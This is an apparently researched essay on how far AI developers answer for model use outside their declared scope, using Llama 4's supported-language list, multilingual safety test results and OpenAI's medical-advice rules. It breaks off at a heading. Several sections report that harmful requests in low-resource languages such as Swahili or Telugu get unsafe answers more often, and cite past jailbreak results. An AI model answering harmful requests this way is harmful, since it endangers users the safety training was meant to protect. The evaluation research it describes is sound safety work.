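# Developer responsibility for AI model behavior outside the declared supported scope

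## What developers declare about a model's scope, and why models work beyond it

AI developers, the companies that train and release models, usually publish each model's declared scope, which lists the languages, subjects, users and uses they are prepared to support. Most models also work outside that scope, and this use can harm people. What the developer then owes those people, and whether the declaration reduces it, depends on contracts, product liability law, AI regulation and some technical facts about how models behave.

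Meta released Llama 4, a family of language models, on April 5, 2025. The accompanying model card places "languages or capabilities beyond those explicitly referenced as supported" out of scope. It lists twelve supported languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. A note adds that the training text covered 200 languages, and that developers may fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) for languages off the list. They are then responsible for using it there "in a safe and responsible manner". By "developers" Meta means the people and businesses that build on its model. "Deployers" is a clearer term for them, since Meta is itself the model's developer.

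Suppose a company in Nairobi puts Llama 4 behind a chat service and its customers write in Swahili, which is not among the twelve supported languages. The model answers anyway, and eventually gives one customer a dangerous answer. Meta can point to its model card. The company can reply that Meta trained the model on 200 languages and advertised this. The customer may never have heard of the card or the advertising.

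The clause covers capabilities as well as languages. Meta tested image understanding with up to five images, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes that ability as English-only, so a Hindi speaker who asks in Hindi about a photograph is arguably out of scope in a supported language. Meta also puts unlisted languages under the same label as illegal uses and uses that its policy forbids, but it treats the languages quite differently. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that deployers may fine-tune for other languages if they keep to the license and the policy. Since the policy has no rule about languages, using the model in Swahili without fine-tuning seems to breach nothing either. Meta has since released a newer family of models, Muse, but its developer site still carries Llama 4, and copies that people have already downloaded will keep working whatever Meta does.

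### Who writes the documents, and whom they bind

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by researchers at Google, proposed the model card, a record of one or two pages to accompany every released model. It would list the model's intended uses, intended users, out-of-scope uses and test results for different groups of people. The idea of listing out-of-scope uses came from warning labels on food and toys. One sample entry rules out texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The paper's worked examples were a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments. Developers now also use model cards for general language models, which, unlike a smile detector, can do a great deal outside their declared scope.

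Mitchell and colleagues advised developers to list, among other things, "related contexts that users could try to apply the model to". A developer who lists such a context has anticipated that use and can hardly claim later to be surprised by it. They also included people affected by a model among the intended readers of its model card, hoping that these people could use the card to pursue remedies. Nothing in that purpose suggests that the card was meant to protect developers from responsibility.

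The developer writes the card alone and nobody signs it. The weight it deserves depends partly on how carefully the developer filled it in, which varies. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a large public repository, as of January 2026, and found a card for 498 of them but safety-specific fields for only 376. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that roughly 60% of a sample of 100 cards covered out-of-scope uses, and *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) suggests that developers may regard the card merely as a marketing tool. Chae and colleagues conclude that a card can pass on information but cannot allocate responsibility between a developer and the companies downstream.

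An acceptable-use policy lists things that users may not do, and developers intend it to be binding. Meta imposes its policy for Llama 4 through the license. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) incorporates the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) by reference, and anyone who clicks "I Accept", or uses or distributes any part of the model, agrees to both. The licensee takes the model "as is", is "solely responsible" for deciding whether a use is appropriate, and assumes the risks. Meta excludes liability for lost profits and for indirect and similar damages under any legal theory, including product liability. The licensee also promises to indemnify Meta (cover its losses) if a third party brings a claim over the licensee's use or distribution of the model. This promise appears in the section on intellectual property, but its wording covers claims of any kind.

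An indemnity makes sense only if outsiders can sue. It determines whether Meta or the Nairobi company ultimately pays, and takes no rights away from a customer who never agreed to the license. Meta's policy is worded to cover everyone who accesses or uses Llama 4, which might seem to include that customer, but Chae and colleagues note that US courts have generally been skeptical of terms behind a hyperlink when the user had no notice of them. The wording also doesn't cover a bystander harmed by the output, who hasn't used the model.

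Many models have no usage policy, or have one that may not be enforceable. Chae and colleagues found a policy for 106 of the 500 models they sampled. Alibaba, whose Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, publishes a usage policy for them but does not mention it in their model cards. It releases most of them under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that grants broad rights without conditions on use. Such a policy is in tension with the license, which will often take precedence.

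Terms of service serve a similar purpose when a company runs the model on its own servers. They bind the account holder, and several sets of terms can apply at once. NVIDIA's page for *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*, which reproduces Meta's card and lets visitors try the model, lists three: NVIDIA's trial terms for the service, an NVIDIA license for the model, and Meta's own license as additional information. Developers disclose less about enforcement than about the rules themselves. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, draws on the center's 2023 survey of ten leading developers. All ten published their permitted, restricted and prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced the policy, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced it. The survey is three years old, and practice may have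 improved since.

The supported-language list is the loosest of these documents, because "supported" has no fixed meaning. Anthropic's *How to use Claude in your preferred language* lists the languages available for the app's menus and buttons, and adds that people can chat with Claude in any language. Microsoft's September 2026 list for its Copilot assistant uses the word for languages in which prompts work across the product's features. Cohere's *Supported Languages*, which covers a model for search and text comparison, warns that performance may vary even among the listed languages. Of these four companies, only Meta explicitly says in its model card that everything off the list is out of scope, and Microsoft's catalog page for the same model, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, presents the twelve listed languages under key capabilities.

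A language list like this does not bind anyone by itself. Customers read it when choosing a product, and it may later be evidence of what the developer led them to expect.

### Unsupported, prohibited and blocked uses

Developers exclude uses in three ways, which their documents often don't distinguish clearly. One is to leave a use unsupported, which means it is possible but comes without assurance. Using Llama 4 in Swahili is an example. Using Claude in a language that Anthropic has not benchmarked is a milder one, because Anthropic's *Multilingual support* describes Claude as capable in many such languages and asks customers to test the ones they need.

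Using a model for a prohibited purpose breaks the developer's terms. Meta forbids using Llama 4 to operate critical infrastructure, even if the operator has a government certificate to run it. Meta's FAQ gives the example of an electric company that wants the model's help managing the city of Burlington's grid. Google publishes a Prohibited Use Policy for its Gemma models and refers to it in their model cards, and DeepSeek attaches use restrictions to the license it wrote for its larger models.

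A blocked use is one that the developer technically prevents. In the clearest current example, Microsoft lists embargoed markets and China (excluding Hong Kong) as places where Copilot is "either not available or not supported", a phrase that combines two kinds of exclusion. A more common block is to train the model to refuse. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a longer paper with the same title as the Stanford post, reports that many developers have used reinforcement learning from human feedback to make models less likely to produce what their policies forbid. In this method, people rate a model's answers and further training favors the kind they prefer. For Llama 2, an early example, Meta aimed this training at criminal activity, hateful content and unqualified professional advice, which closely matched its policy. This kind of block can fail because the training gives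 the model a tendency to refuse but doesn't remove its ability to comply. Meta's policy therefore also forbids users from circumventing safety measures or enabling functions that Meta has disabled.

Of the three kinds of exclusion, only a block changes the model's output. Leaving a language off the supported list only withholds the developer's assurance, and a policy only forbids a use. Llama 4 would produce the same Swahili whether the list had twelve languages or two hundred, and the same text for the Burlington grid operator whether or not the policy mentioned infrastructure.

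Meta restricts the use of its multimodal Llama 4 models in the European Union by license rather than by technical means. Under its policy, individuals who live in the EU and companies based there receive no license for these models, which take images as well as text. The downloaded files would still run in the EU as they do in the United States. A company based elsewhere may sell European customers a product that contains the model, as Meta explains in its FAQ.

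Developers cannot easily check whether people who download a model comply with its terms. Meta states that it has no access to the inputs or outputs of copies that others run, unless someone sends or publishes them. It can withdraw the license of a user who breaks the terms, if it finds out. The company running a hosted model such as Copilot can much more easily notice a forbidden use and stop it.

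The kind of exclusion also matters when judging the user. The grid operator broke a promise, and a developer could reasonably call that misuse. Meta expressly allowed what the Nairobi company did, provided the company took care. Describing both uses only as "out of scope" would hide the difference most relevant to blame.

### Why the abilities extend past the list

In pre-training, a developer trains a language model to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text, repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. Llama 4 Scout, the smaller of the two released models, was trained on about 40 trillion tokens, according to the card in NVIDIA's copy. The data came from public sources, licensed data and Meta's own services, including public posts on Facebook and Instagram. That much text contains many languages and most subjects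 that people write about, and the model acquires some skill in many of them. Meta chose which twelve languages to list as supported, but no mechanism inside the model restricts it to those languages.

Skills also transfer between languages. The same parameters process all of them, so much of what a model learns from English text is available to it in other languages. A model can answer a chemistry question in Swahili without having seen a Swahili chemistry textbook, as long as it knows enough Swahili to connect the words with what it learned elsewhere. Later training to follow instructions carries over in much the same way, so a model tuned mostly on a few languages can usually hold a conversation in others. The transfer is incomplete and generally weaker for languages with little text, so Anthropic publishes Claude's scores on Global-MMLU, a knowledge test in 42 languages, as percentages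 of the same model's English score.

Meta's card has a more extreme case. In the MTOB benchmark, the model receives a book about Kalamang, a language of western Papua with very few speakers, and has to translate between Kalamang and English. Kalamang is not one of the twelve supported languages. With half the book in its prompt, Llama 4 Maverick, the larger model, scored 54.0 translating into Kalamang and 46.4 translating into English. The scores are in chrF, which measures character overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Meta reports the result as evidence that the model can handle long documents, so it would be unfair to read it as a promise about languages. But it does show how little text in a language a model can need to do something useful in that language.

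Safety training and filters don't extend as far as a model's abilities. Those abilities come from trillions of tokens, while refusals come from a far smaller set of examples that the developer adds late in training. Writing or generating these examples and checking them requires some knowledge of how people phrase harmful requests in the language concerned. Filters are separate programs that scan the model's inputs and outputs. They are trained on labeled samples of harmful text and tend to miss more in languages with few samples. Some safety behavior does transfer between languages, as knowledge of chemistry does. Researchers usually measure how much fails to transfer by the unsafe response rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing or redirecting.

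Meta reports that it combined human-written and synthetic data for safety fine-tuning, included multilingual content specialists in its red team (testers who try to provoke harmful output), and evaluated Llama models together with Llama Guard 3, one of its filters. It does not say in the model card which languages the safety training or the filter covers, so a deployer in Nairobi cannot learn from the card whether Swahili has most of the protection that English has, or hardly any. Ordinary use would not reveal this either, because a model can be fluent in a language in which its refusals are unreliable, and users are likely to take the fluency as a sign that the whole system works.

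In its suggested system prompt, the standing instruction that a deployer gives the model, Meta lists the twelve languages but then asks the model to reply in whatever language the user writes. A deployer who copied the prompt would not strictly limit the model to those twelve. But Meta describes the prompt as a template to customize, and it repeatedly urges deployers to add filters and do their own safety testing.

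### Stated risks and recorded harms

If developers wrote their model cards with a good idea of where harm would occur, that would be a reason to give the cards some legal weight. *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, offers the largest relevant comparison. They collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, misuse, out-of-scope uses and similar topics. They found such sections in 64,116 cards, or 14%. About 85% of these had no substantive content, mostly because the author had left the default template in place. The remaining 9,668 cards yielded 37,401 mentions of risks, many of them duplicates.

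The researchers then sorted these mentions into seven categories and did the same with 869 incidents from the January 2025 version of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI. The five largest categories were as follows.

| Type of risk | Share of risk mentions in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
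| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Developers were right to worry about bias and malfunction, which together accounted for about half of the incidents. But malicious use had a share of incidents more than five times its share of mentions. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that developers find these harms hard to foresee because they depend on what people choose to do with a model.

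The language model GPT-4o did the extraction and sorting. It agreed with human annotators on 90% of 50 sampled cards for extraction and 84% of 50 sampled risks for sorting. That is good enough for a gap of 4% against 22%, but probably not for 10% against 13%. A more important limitation is that the study compares categories and does not match incidents with the cards of the models that caused them. Some incidents, such as a warehouse robot rupturing a can of bear spray, have nothing to do with downloadable language models. What enters the database also depends on news coverage. We therefore cannot use the study to estimate how often harm arises from a use that the developer had excluded. The finding about templates is more reliable and perhaps matters more here. In most cards that have a section on risk or scope, nobody made a considered decision about what to put in it. Meta's choice of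 twelve languages was a considered decision, and a court or regulator would have reason to treat it differently from boilerplate.

### Three positions on responsibility

One possible answer is that the declaration settles responsibility. Meta listed twelve languages and the Nairobi company chose a thirteenth, so the company answers for what followed. Some proposals for better documentation come close to this. *Building Trust* (2024) recommends that cards include a "scope" section to exclude known issues that the producer "has no intent or ability to resolve". Its example is a model released without protections, for which prompt injections (inputs that smuggle in new instructions) would be out of scope. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) repeats the recommendation. A decent argument for it is that no developer can test 200 languages to one standard, and developers would have less reason to publish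 an honest list if it gave them no protection. But "intent or ability" covers both developers who cannot fix a problem and those who would rather not. The first group has a better excuse, and a rule that accepted the declaration as final would treat both the same.

At the other extreme, the declaration is irrelevant and the developer answers for whatever the model does. The sentence about twelve languages took Meta almost no effort to write and changed no output, and the customer in Nairobi suffers the same harm with or without it. This position protects injured people best, and it removes the temptation to keep the supported list short while benefiting from much wider use. But it gives a developer no credit for a clear warning, even against a deployer who read and ignored it.

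The third position is that the declaration counts, but only together with what the developer knew, what it could control and what it promoted. For Llama 4, these factors support different conclusions. Meta knew that people would use the model beyond the listed languages, since it wrote a rule for them. It had full control over the training text and the safety training before release, but almost none over downloaded copies afterward. In its launch post, Meta promoted the 200 languages as a basis for fine-tuning, which fits the card, but in the card it also describes its AI as "meant to serve everyone". Someone who applied this standard would probably give the scope clause real weight against the Nairobi company, which had the card and could have run tests, and much less against the customer.

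This third approach initially seems the most plausible, but if a developer's duties grow with its knowledge, the developer has an incentive not to test the languages it leaves off the list. The standard can work only if "knew" includes what a reasonably careful developer would have found out by looking.

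## Testing safety in languages that are not on the supported list

A developer can test its model's safety in an unsupported language, such as Swahili, by making the same harmful requests in that language and in English and counting the unsafe answers in each. Testers also ask ordinary questions in both languages, because a model may give few unsafe answers in Swahili only because it can barely write the language. Researchers and governments that have run such tests have mostly found more unsafe answers in other languages than in English. The size of the gap depends heavily on the model, the requests and the grader, so a developer cannot assume that a figure from someone else's test applies to its own model.

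Two recent documents give detailed advice on testing safety in multiple languages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). It covers weapons and hacking, but most of its advice applies to any harmful request. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes a joint exercise in which nine government bodies, from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere, tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages.

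### Choosing languages and writing requests

Usage data are the obvious place to start. A company that hosts its own model can count which languages people use with it. For downloaded copies of Llama 4, Meta would have to ask hosting companies or rely on figures about speakers and markets. Either way, the count will miss people who tried their own language, got poor answers and switched to English. It is also a poor guide to deliberate misuse, which need not follow ordinary usage.

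The Frontier Model Forum suggests full testing for priority languages, basic testing for a second group, and a minimum safety standard for low-resource languages (those with little text available for training and testing). It suggests broader coverage where the concern is deliberate misuse. Most existing safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. With so many languages, developers can reasonably skip most of them, but it is hard to justify skipping Swahili, which tens of millions of people speak.

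The cheapest way to produce test requests in a new language is to machine-translate English ones. In the joint exercise, native speakers checked the results, and the Cantonese translations needed extensive correction because the software kept mixing in Mandarin. Even a correctly translated request can be a bad test. One request was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". The Cantonese grader applied Canadian law, under which that copyright expired in 2016, so the model had no reason to refuse.

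A translated test set also covers only the harms in the English original. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that most test sets are still translations, which miss harms rooted in local life. It cites a case that Inuwa-Dutse documented in 2025, in which an OpenAI model told Hausa users that toxic local products were safe for people. An English test set is unlikely to mention those products. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that requests adapted to local settings exposed failures in leading open models that translated requests had missed.

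A careful developer needs both test requests translated from English and requests that native speakers write from scratch. The translated requests allow a matched comparison, in which only the language changes, and the others cover what the English set leaves out.

The harmless questions need matching too, partly because a model that refused everything in Telugu would get a perfect safety score. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that some refused too many harmless requests in low-resource scripts. It also found that safety verdicts on the same request agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. If agreement requires all 12 verdicts to match, this figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that independently gave a safe answer 85% of the time in every language would agree across all 12 only about 14% of the time.

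### Grading the answers

Large tests usually use another language model as the grader, because hiring speakers is expensive and there are thousands of answers to grade. In the joint exercise, people also graded the answers, and they disagreed with the automated grader on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 8.9% in Farsi. The problem is not confined to low-resource languages, since Japanese has plenty of text. The disagreements most often arose when the model gave a warning followed by harmful content, and the automated grader marked the answer safe because of the warning.

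Only someone who speaks the language would notice some of the errors. When a model was asked in Farsi for defense secrets, it refused to disclose any but recommended passing such information on through messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers. The automated grader accepted the answer. Human graders also have limits. Vij and colleagues had few reviewers for most languages and only one for Farsi, and some reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same request again. The Frontier Model Forum recommends validating an automated grader separately in each language and reporting how often human graders disagree.

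Garbled answers can also make a model look safer than it is. When testers asked a model in Telugu about the parentage of someone in Yokohama, it gave a muddled answer about the film industry, then switched to English to discuss Reese Witherspoon. Such an answer helps nobody do harm, so a grader who can choose only between "safe" and "unsafe" will probably mark it safe. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) makes the general point that grammatical breakdown often confounds safety results in languages a model handles poorly. Graders need a third label for answers that are incoherent or off topic. Without one, a developer may mistake incompetence for safety, and the next version of the model, which writes better Telugu, could be more dangerous.

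### How far safety falls outside English

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, November 2025) reports results for six models in ten languages. The tests used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses in six of those languages when the requests were made plainly, without any attempt to trick the model.

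| Model | English | Spanish | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 8.5 | 42.5 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 4.0 | 24.0 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 44.5 | 17.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 35.5 |

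English was the safest language for three of the four open Llama and Qwen models, while Llama 3.1 70B did much better in Spanish. The test included English, Spanish and German from Meta's list of eight supported languages for Llama 3.1. The 8B model had lower rates in those three (6 to 13.5%) than in any of the seven unlisted languages (15 to 54%). The 70B model's results matched the list less closely, since it did about as well in Chinese and Arabic as in English. Meta's list was therefore a rough guide to where protection was weak. That supports Meta's claim to have given a meaningful warning, but it also means Meta could have found the gap by testing.

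Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers at rates between 1.5% and 6% in all ten languages, with English and Swahili tied for the worst. English had 12 unsafe answers and Bengali, the best language, had 3, so the ranking is not very reliable. On a second set of 520 requests, Sonnet's rate in English was 0.4%, in the middle of the range, and its worst rate was 1.5%, in Swahili. GPT-4o's rates were nearly as even across languages. Large gaps between languages are evidently avoidable, at least for a well-funded developer.

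Unsafe answers were more common where models were weaker in general. Atil and colleagues compared the HarmBench rates with scores on a translated knowledge test and found a rank correlation of −0.70, where −1 would mean that higher ability always went with fewer unsafe answers. The knowledge test has no Turkish or Telugu version, so the figure covers eight languages. It also seems to pool the six models, in which case part of the correlation reflects Sonnet and GPT-4o being both more capable and safer than the others. Still, developers usually have ability scores already and could use them to decide which languages to test for safety first.

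The grading has some problems. GPT-4o graded every answer, including its own. Native speakers checked samples in nine of the languages, but the researchers had not yet found a Swahili speaker, so the Swahili figures are unverified. The researchers also did not count garbled answers as unsafe, which may be why Qwen2.5 7B looks much safer in Swahili than in Bengali. It scored 35% on the knowledge test in Swahili, where guessing among four options would give 25%.

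*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a smaller test of Llama 3.1 8B, in which the model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English and 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests (9.3%) across five other languages. In Swahili, 8 of 75 answers were unsafe (about 11%), compared with 45% in the test by Atil and colleagues. Chance cannot explain a difference of that size, so it must come from the requests, the translations or the grader. The smaller test used a 1B version of Llama Guard 3 as its grader. Swahili is not on that model's list of supported languages, and no Swahili speaker checked its results.

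An advantage of the joint government exercise is that its main figures come from human grading. On average, people accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of English, though both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category of harm.

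One of the two models lists only English as a supported language, so nine of the ten languages were out of scope for it. Vij and colleagues anonymize the results, so readers cannot tell whether the model that lists more languages did better. Neither model lists Cantonese, but both seemed to understand it and gave unacceptable answers about as often when tested in Cantonese as in English. However, the Cantonese tests covered only privacy, sensitive information and intellectual property, and the models usually replied in Mandarin, English or a mixture. In Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the organizers warn against using the results to judge whether either model is safe.

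Newer models generally do better on plain requests, and *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found only one model with a harmful response rate above 10% in any of four low-resource languages. The remaining failures may be partly due to refusals not triggering. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the internal activity that accompanies refusal in English. For harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, less than 10% of that signal remained in most combinations of model and language. The models represented translated and locally adapted versions of a request almost identically, which suggests that they encoded the meaning without connecting it to refusal.

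Other researchers are more hopeful about transfer. In a study reviewed by Lemofouet and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that refusal has a shared internal structure across languages in which models have been made safe. Both findings can be true if requests in neglected languages rarely activate that structure. In another study from the review, Upadhayay and Behzadan found that fine-tuning a model on a new language can weaken its refusals even when all the training examples are harmless. Testing the original Llama 4 would therefore not settle how safe a version fine-tuned for Swahili is.

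### Whether the filters cover the same languages

A deployed product usually combines a model with filters. The Frontier Model Forum says it remains unclear whether the model or the filters account for the weaker results outside English, and recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. In practice, testers run the requests on the model alone, then check how many of its unsafe answers the filter catches, and finally test the whole product. Testing only the finished product would hide which part had failed. It would also overstate the safety of a downloadable model, since a deployer can leave the filter out.

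A safety filter doesn't always support the same languages as the model it is used with. Meta's documentation for Llama Guard 3 lists the same eight languages as for Llama 3.1, but not the four that Meta added for Llama 4 (Arabic, Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese). A deployer who pairs this filter with Llama 4, as Meta did in its own evaluations, is therefore relying on a filter that doesn't officially support a third of the model's supported languages.

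Other filters cover more languages. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), PolyGuard covers 17 and Qwen3Guard covers 119. Alibaba also lists 119 languages for the Qwen3 models themselves, so on paper Qwen3Guard covers every language they support. But the multilingual training data for these filters relies substantially on machine translations of English examples, so it may miss the same local harms that translated tests miss. Even for a listed language, only a test in that language can show how well a filter works.

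Results from local filters suggest some of what general filters miss. Lemofouet and colleagues describe SEALGuard, a filter that Shan and colleagues trained on translated and locally sourced requests in nine languages. Its success rate in stopping harmful requests was 48% higher than Llama Guard's. Lemofouet and colleagues also cite Bell and colleagues, who found that for most low-resource languages, translating text into English before checking it for toxicity works better than using a multilingual filter.

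### An invented example with 400 requests

Suppose a developer tests its model on 400 harmful requests in English and the same 400 in an unsupported language. Graders find 4 unsafe answers in English (1%) and 48 in the other language (12%). The 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance variation in a sample of this size, are far apart, at about 0.4 to 2.5% for English and about 9 to 16% for the other language. Because the requests match, the developer can also say that at least 44 of them got an unsafe answer only in the unsupported language.

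That is enough to establish a real difference on requests like these if the grading is sound, but the interval does not account for grading errors. Suppose speakers of the unsupported language recheck the answers and find that the automated grader wrongly flagged 5% of the safe ones but missed no unsafe ones. The true number of unsafe answers is then about 29 rather than 48, and the rate is about 7%. Garbled answers can make the measured rate too low. If 80 of the 400 answers were gibberish that the grader had marked safe, the rate among intelligible answers would be 48 out of 320, or 15%.

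Filters can widen the gap between languages. If a model gives 4 unsafe answers in English and 48 in an unsupported language, and the filter stops 3 of the 4 but only 12 of the 48, then 1 unsafe answer gets through in English and 36 in the other language. The model alone is 12 times as likely to give an unsafe answer in the unsupported language, but with the filter the product is 36 times as likely to.

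The 12% is a share of harmful requests, which most people never make. If a service handles a million messages a month in the language and one in 10,000 is harmful, the bare model would give about 12 unsafe answers a month. The rate also doesn't measure severity, since a spiteful email counts the same as instructions for making a poison. It applies to one version of the model, tested on one set of requests in one language, and might be higher or lower in the neighboring language.

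Even this crude result affects the developer's responsibility, because the developer can no longer say that it has no information about the language. It now knows of a specific weakness and has to decide whether to fix it, restrict use of the language or warn people.

### Early warnings and a voluntary pledge

Large developers have had reason to run such tests for some years. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach succeeded in getting GPT-4 to answer harmful requests 79% of the time in low-resource languages, against less than 15% in high-resource ones. These results don't show how current models behave, but since their publication no large developer can plausibly claim that the problem was unknown.

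Meta had an even earlier warning from its social network. Facebook grew quickly in Myanmar while the company had very few people who could review posts in Burmese, only two in early 2015 according to a 2018 Reuters report. Hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, spread widely on the site. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh after the army began a campaign of violence in August 2017, and UN investigators described Facebook the following year as a useful instrument for those spreading hate. It is hard to say how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook. The company conceded in 2018 that it had not done enough, and by the end of that year it had about a hundred Burmese-speaking reviewers. The comparison with AI models is loose, because a model writes its own text while a social network distributes what its users write. But in both cases a product can work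 in a language long before its maker can detect what is going wrong in that language.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta were among the developers that signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the AI summit there in February 2026, according to The Asia Group's *India’s AI Trajectory*. Meta signed ten months after publishing the Llama 4 card. Millennium Post's *Leading AI firms, innovators make ‘New Delhi AI Impact Pledge’* gives the fullest account of the wording. The signatories promise to evaluate "multilingual capabilities on a subset of languages and cultural contexts" and to work with local groups on tests for underrepresented languages. They will choose the tools, benchmarks and AI systems themselves.

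A company could keep that promise without running any safety tests, because the wording is about capability and the quality of users' experience. It could also choose only languages that it already supports. The companies separately promised to publish statistics on how people use AI by the next summit, but they apparently set no deadline for the language tests. The commitments are voluntary. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and critics who thought they ignored many safety issues.

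In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcome the pledge as a first step but want independent testers and want companies to publish detailed results regularly. A deployer in Nairobi could then check the model's unsafe response rate in Swahili, and who graded the responses, before offering it to customers.

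## Comparing the terms with real use: health and legal advice

A developer can also exclude a use in a language it supports. OpenAI forbids some kinds of medical advice on ChatGPT in every language, including English. But it also invites Americans to connect their medical records to ChatGPT, and hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health every week. How much weight the exclusion deserves depends partly on how consistent it is with the company's other conduct.

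To check whether a developer's terms match real use, we need four easily misread records for the same domain and period: the terms, the developer's promotion, what users do, and what the model answers.

| Record | Where to find it | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Usage policy and terms of service, in dated copies | Applying today's wording to last year's harm |
| Promotion | Launch posts, advertising, executives' statements | Skipping the limits printed beside the promises |
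| Use | Usage statistics, surveys, chat logs | Counting every health question as a forbidden one |
| Answers | Outside tests, logs produced in lawsuits | Testing single questions when harm builds up over months |

### What OpenAI forbids and what it sells

On October 29, 2025, OpenAI rewrote the relevant rule in its *Usage Policies*, which now prohibit providing "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The rule appears in a list headed "Protect people", along with terrorism and weapons development. The company's terms of service are milder. As quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Health, says 230 million users ask about health*, they state only that the service is not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, which by itself would make those uses unsupported rather than prohibited.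 Neither document technically prevents these uses.

It isn't clear whom the rule binds, since a patient who asks about her own pills is not obviously "providing" advice to anyone. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), in a suit by a Florida pastor, reads the new rule as covering her. On this reading, OpenAI previously forbade users only from giving medical advice to others, and now also forbids them from getting personal advice for themselves. OpenAI's executives described the change as a consolidation of existing limits and said the model would behave as before, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Health and Legal Responses Are Unchanged After Policy Rewrite*. The law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* similarly told clients that people could still ask for medical and legal advice, and that the revisions were essentially an attempt to limit liability.

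The rule applies to "tailored" advice, so general facts about an epilepsy drug are allowed, but a dosing schedule for one particular woman presumably isn't. Yet ten weeks after the rewrite, OpenAI announced a product whose main attraction is tailoring. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) invites people to connect their medical records and fitness apps so that ChatGPT can explain their test results, prepare them for appointments and advise them on diet and exercise. It also states that the product is not for diagnosis or treatment and should support doctors' care, not replace it.

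Explaining someone's cholesterol results isn't necessarily diagnosis, so the post doesn't flatly contradict the policy. But users can hardly tell where permitted personalization ends, because they would need the medical knowledge they came for. OpenAI also reports that more than 260 physicians rated its models' output over 600,000 times across 30 areas. This is evidence of care, but it also makes it hard for OpenAI to treat medical questions as an unexpected use.

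The usage figures make that even harder. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about health care, and that over 40 million people ask about it every day. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that 230 million people a week were asking health questions in January 2026, and more than 300 million by July. These totals include people comparing insurance plans or looking for a recipe, and OpenAI's headline figures don't separate them from people who want a diagnosis or dosing advice.

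OpenAI originally gave health conversations their own space inside ChatGPT. Fierce Healthcare reports that more than 70% of early users kept asking their health questions in the ordinary chat, and OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT use connected records there too, with the user's permission. That was probably sensible product design, but a company that can see users departing from the intended use and redesign its product around them can't easily argue that it could do nothing about other unintended uses.

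### What the models answer

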